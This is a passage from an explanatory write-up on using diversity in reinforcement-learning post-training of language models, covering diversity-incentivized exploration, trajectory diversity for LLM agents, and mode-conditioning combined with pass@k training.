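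Another option is to use diversity to guide the search without changing which policy is best. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewards variety among answers with a formula designed to do this. For language models that act as agents, *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) requires the user to specify which differences count, much as Eysenbach and colleagues did when they gave the discriminator only the ant's position.

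Separate strategies and pass@k training can also work together. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) used supervised training to create distinct modes in separate models before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, pass@1 on a mathematics test was the same as with standard preparation, but pass@k was higher from k = 2 onwards. The advantage remained when reinforcement learning optimised pass@k.
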